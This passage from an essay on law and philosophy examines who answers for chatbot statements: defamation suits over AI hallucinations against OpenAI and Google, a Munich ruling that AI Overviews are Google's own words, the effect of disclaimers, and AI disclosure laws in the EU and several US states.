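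This is a fair answer to Löhr's worry that nobody could have predicted the particular words. An operator can be responsible for the range of things a chatbot may say without foreseeing each sentence. But control is easier to show over a job title than over medical advice. The clinic could block one word, but the pharmacy can't reasonably block "yes". The pharmacy can still restrict the chatbot to drug pairs it has tested, or switch the chatbot off.

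### Falsehoods about other people

Moffatt was the person the chatbot had misinformed. In a defamation case, the person who sues is usually the subject of the statement, and the listener is only a witness.

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Riehl knew ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as stating actual facts. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, since a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Walters also admitted he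 had suffered no actual damages. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to offer more than limited lessons.

Other claimants have stronger facts. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, began losing customers who had read in Google's search results that it had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the government had never sued the company. Unlike Riehl, these readers evidently believed the machine and acted on what it said. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel, an American law firm, Wolf River wants more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

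The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of rape. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, relying partly on Walters and on its warnings to users. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) denied that request in July. The Georgia court had decided Walters after both sides gathered evidence, but in Starbuck's case nobody had yet established which warnings, if any, Google had shown to the people who read about him. Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared, so he can argue that the company knew about the problem and did nothing.

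Part of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output. He says it stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he had accused of constantly making things up. Judge Adams allowed both allegations because a claim need only be possible at this stage, a very low standard, and the judge wouldn't rule out that the AI could examine its own design. Google's records could confirm or refute the number of users, if it keeps such records. But a chatbot's account of why its makers built it a certain way deserves little weight by itself, because a model can make up a confession as fluently as it can make up a criminal conviction.

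A Munich court went further than any of the American ones. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams. LG München I (2026), the court's judgment of 28 May, records that when someone typed the company's name, Google's search box suggested the query that led to the false summary. The court issued a temporary injunction, rejecting Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and so was liable only once someone had alerted it to an obvious violation. As The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains, the summaries contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, so the court treated them as Google's own statements. Otherwise the publishers would have had no effective remedy, because the linked websites contained nothing false about them.

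Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this view from different areas of law. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle under competition law. Google has said it will appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (Security Management, 2026).

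### Whether a warning takes the assurance back

A line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes looks like Hinchman's "don't take my word for it". The Georgia court gave such warnings considerable weight, and Goldman points out that if they are enough to prevent liability, defamation suits against AI companies are unlikely to succeed.

Google made a similar argument in Munich, saying that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the summary was a self-contained statement with no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if people generally thought it unreliable. I think this is a strong point about disclaimers, because Google offers the summary to save people from reading the linked pages, and then argues in its defence that they should have read them.

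The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Riehl was an experienced user who had seen the warnings and didn't believe the output. Most patients aren't like him. Tedone (2026) suggests in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that warnings may count for less as people come to rely on AI for everyday and professional decisions.

A general warning is also poor evidence about any particular answer. "AI can make mistakes" is true of a chatbot that errs once in ten answers and of one that errs once in ten thousand, and pharmacists can make mistakes too. A specific warning could be more useful. For example, if patients were warned that nobody has tested the chatbot on people with kidney disease, they would know which answers to check.

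A warning can withdraw an assurance without cancelling liability. Even if the pharmacy made clear that no pharmacist vouches for the chatbot, a legislature could still make the pharmacy pay for the chatbot's dangerous mistakes, as it might for a faulty blood-pressure monitor. Such a rule would protect the patient even though no one had vouched for the advice she received.

### What liability gives the listener

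Moran's speaker takes responsibility freely and openly, but a court forced it on Air Canada after the airline denied having any. If the assurance has to come from the speaker, a court can't supply it afterwards. A defender of the assurance view could answer that companies now know the risk. A pharmacy that installs a chatbot in a country where courts will hold it to the chatbot's answers has arguably accepted responsibility in advance, as a shop does when it hires an assistant. That is plausible if the pharmacy tells patients it accepts responsibility, and less plausible if its terms of use deny it.

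Who is owed the responsibility also matters. Moffatt's case fits the assurance view best, because the airline had to compensate the person who had asked, relied on the answer and lost money. In Hamm, an association won without showing that the chatbot had misled any patient. Walters and the Munich publishers complained about what a machine had told other people. Rules like these may lead to more careful chatbot answers for everyone, but they don't require anyone to explain to the patient's sister why the two drugs are safe together.

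How strongly liability encourages companies to prevent false answers depends on how often people claim and how much they get. If one misled passenger in a hundred pursued an airline for $650.88, each wrong answer would cost the airline about $6.50 on average, which may be less than the cost of preventing it. A claim as large as Wolf River's, for $100 million, could be a much stronger incentive. On the reliability view, liability is valuable to the extent that it reduces false answers, though it would also compensate the patient if one got through.

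The proxy theory also requires a principal who can answer for what the machine says. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July, Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a new legal structure, the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. If such a firm ran the pharmacy, a patient might be able to sue it and recover whatever money it had, but she might still find that no human had made the decision she was complaining about.

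### When a machine must identify itself

None of this helps a patient whose hidden chatbot told her the truth. Negligent misrepresentation and defamation both require a false statement, so her complaint about Dan depends on disclosure rules. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, compare several, including the European Union's AI Act and laws in Maine, California, New York and Utah. California also has an older law on bots, from 2018. The main duties are these:

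| Law | Who must disclose | When | Does it cover true, harmless speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of systems that talk to people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Yes |
| Maine's chatbot law | Businesses using chatbots with consumers | When a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot human | Yes |
| California's 2018 bot law | Anyone using a bot online to sell something or influence a vote | When they hide it to deceive people about the content | Mostly not |
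| California's companion-chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | When a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with reminders every three hours | Yes |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation | Yes |
| Utah's consumer law | Businesses, and people in licensed occupations | When a customer clearly asks; for licensed occupations, at the start of high-risk uses | Yes |
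| Utah's mental-health chatbot law | Suppliers of these chatbots | Before use, after a week's absence, and when asked | Yes |

The AI Act set August 2026 as the start of the chatbot duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying a different duty in Article 50, marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and only for systems already on the market. The chatbot duty's exception for obvious cases could become large. Frei and Sparzynski report that some people think it already exempts ChatGPT. A pharmacy with an unmarked chat window might one day claim the exception too, but it could hardly do so if the window showed Dan's photograph.

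California's 2018 law gives a different result. It applies only if the person using the bot means to mislead people about its identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message. A pharmacy that invents Dan but gives only accurate answers probably doesn't break it. Someone who cares only about reliability would want a similar rule, because to them hiding the machine matters only when it helps with another deception. California's companion-chatbot law wouldn't help the patient either, because it excludes bots used only for customer service.

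She does best in Utah, where she is entitled to a true answer if she asks whether she is talking to a person. But most people who want to know don't ask directly, so the duty on licensed occupations may be more useful. It is meant for situations like medical advice, where people can't easily judge what they are told and may rely on it for a serious decision.

People have limited means of enforcing these duties. The Munich court noted that under the AI Act itself, people can only complain to the market surveillance authority, though they keep any claims they have under other laws. California's companion law lets people sue only if the violation injured them. A listener may therefore be entitled to a label but have no claim against a company that omits it if the omission caused them no loss.

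Neither Europe's broader rule nor California's narrower one settles whether an AI wrongs a listener by hiding what it is, if what it said was true. Legislators may require labels because voters like them, or because labels are cheaper to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

### What each rule protects

Most of the disclosure rules protect a listener's knowledge of whether the speaker is an AI. In experiments, telling people that an argument came from an AI has usually done little to make it less persuasive. Frei and Sparzynski doubt that disclosure does much for people attached to an AI companion, who may attribute feelings to it even when they know it is an AI. They prefer a bill proposed in North Carolina, which would require companions to state that they are not sentient and don't experience emotions like love. That requirement would address sincerity, at least for a chatbot that says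 it loves its user. Utah's rule on direct questions also protects sincerity, though only about whether the speaker is an AI, and California's 2018 law does so by targeting people who use a false identity to deceive.

The law protects reliability mainly through the courts. The Canadian tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care over accuracy, and the Georgia court asked much the same question about OpenAI. None of the disclosure rules in the table would require the pharmacy to publish how often its chatbot approves dangerous combinations.

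The German rulings are mainly about accountability, since the courts settled whose statement it was before considering what was wrong with it. Article 50 also contains a less familiar rule that accepts accountability in place of disclosure. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must say that an AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written report about a drug shortage without a label if an editor has checked it and the paper answers for it, so readers will know where to complain even if they never learn that an AI wrote it.
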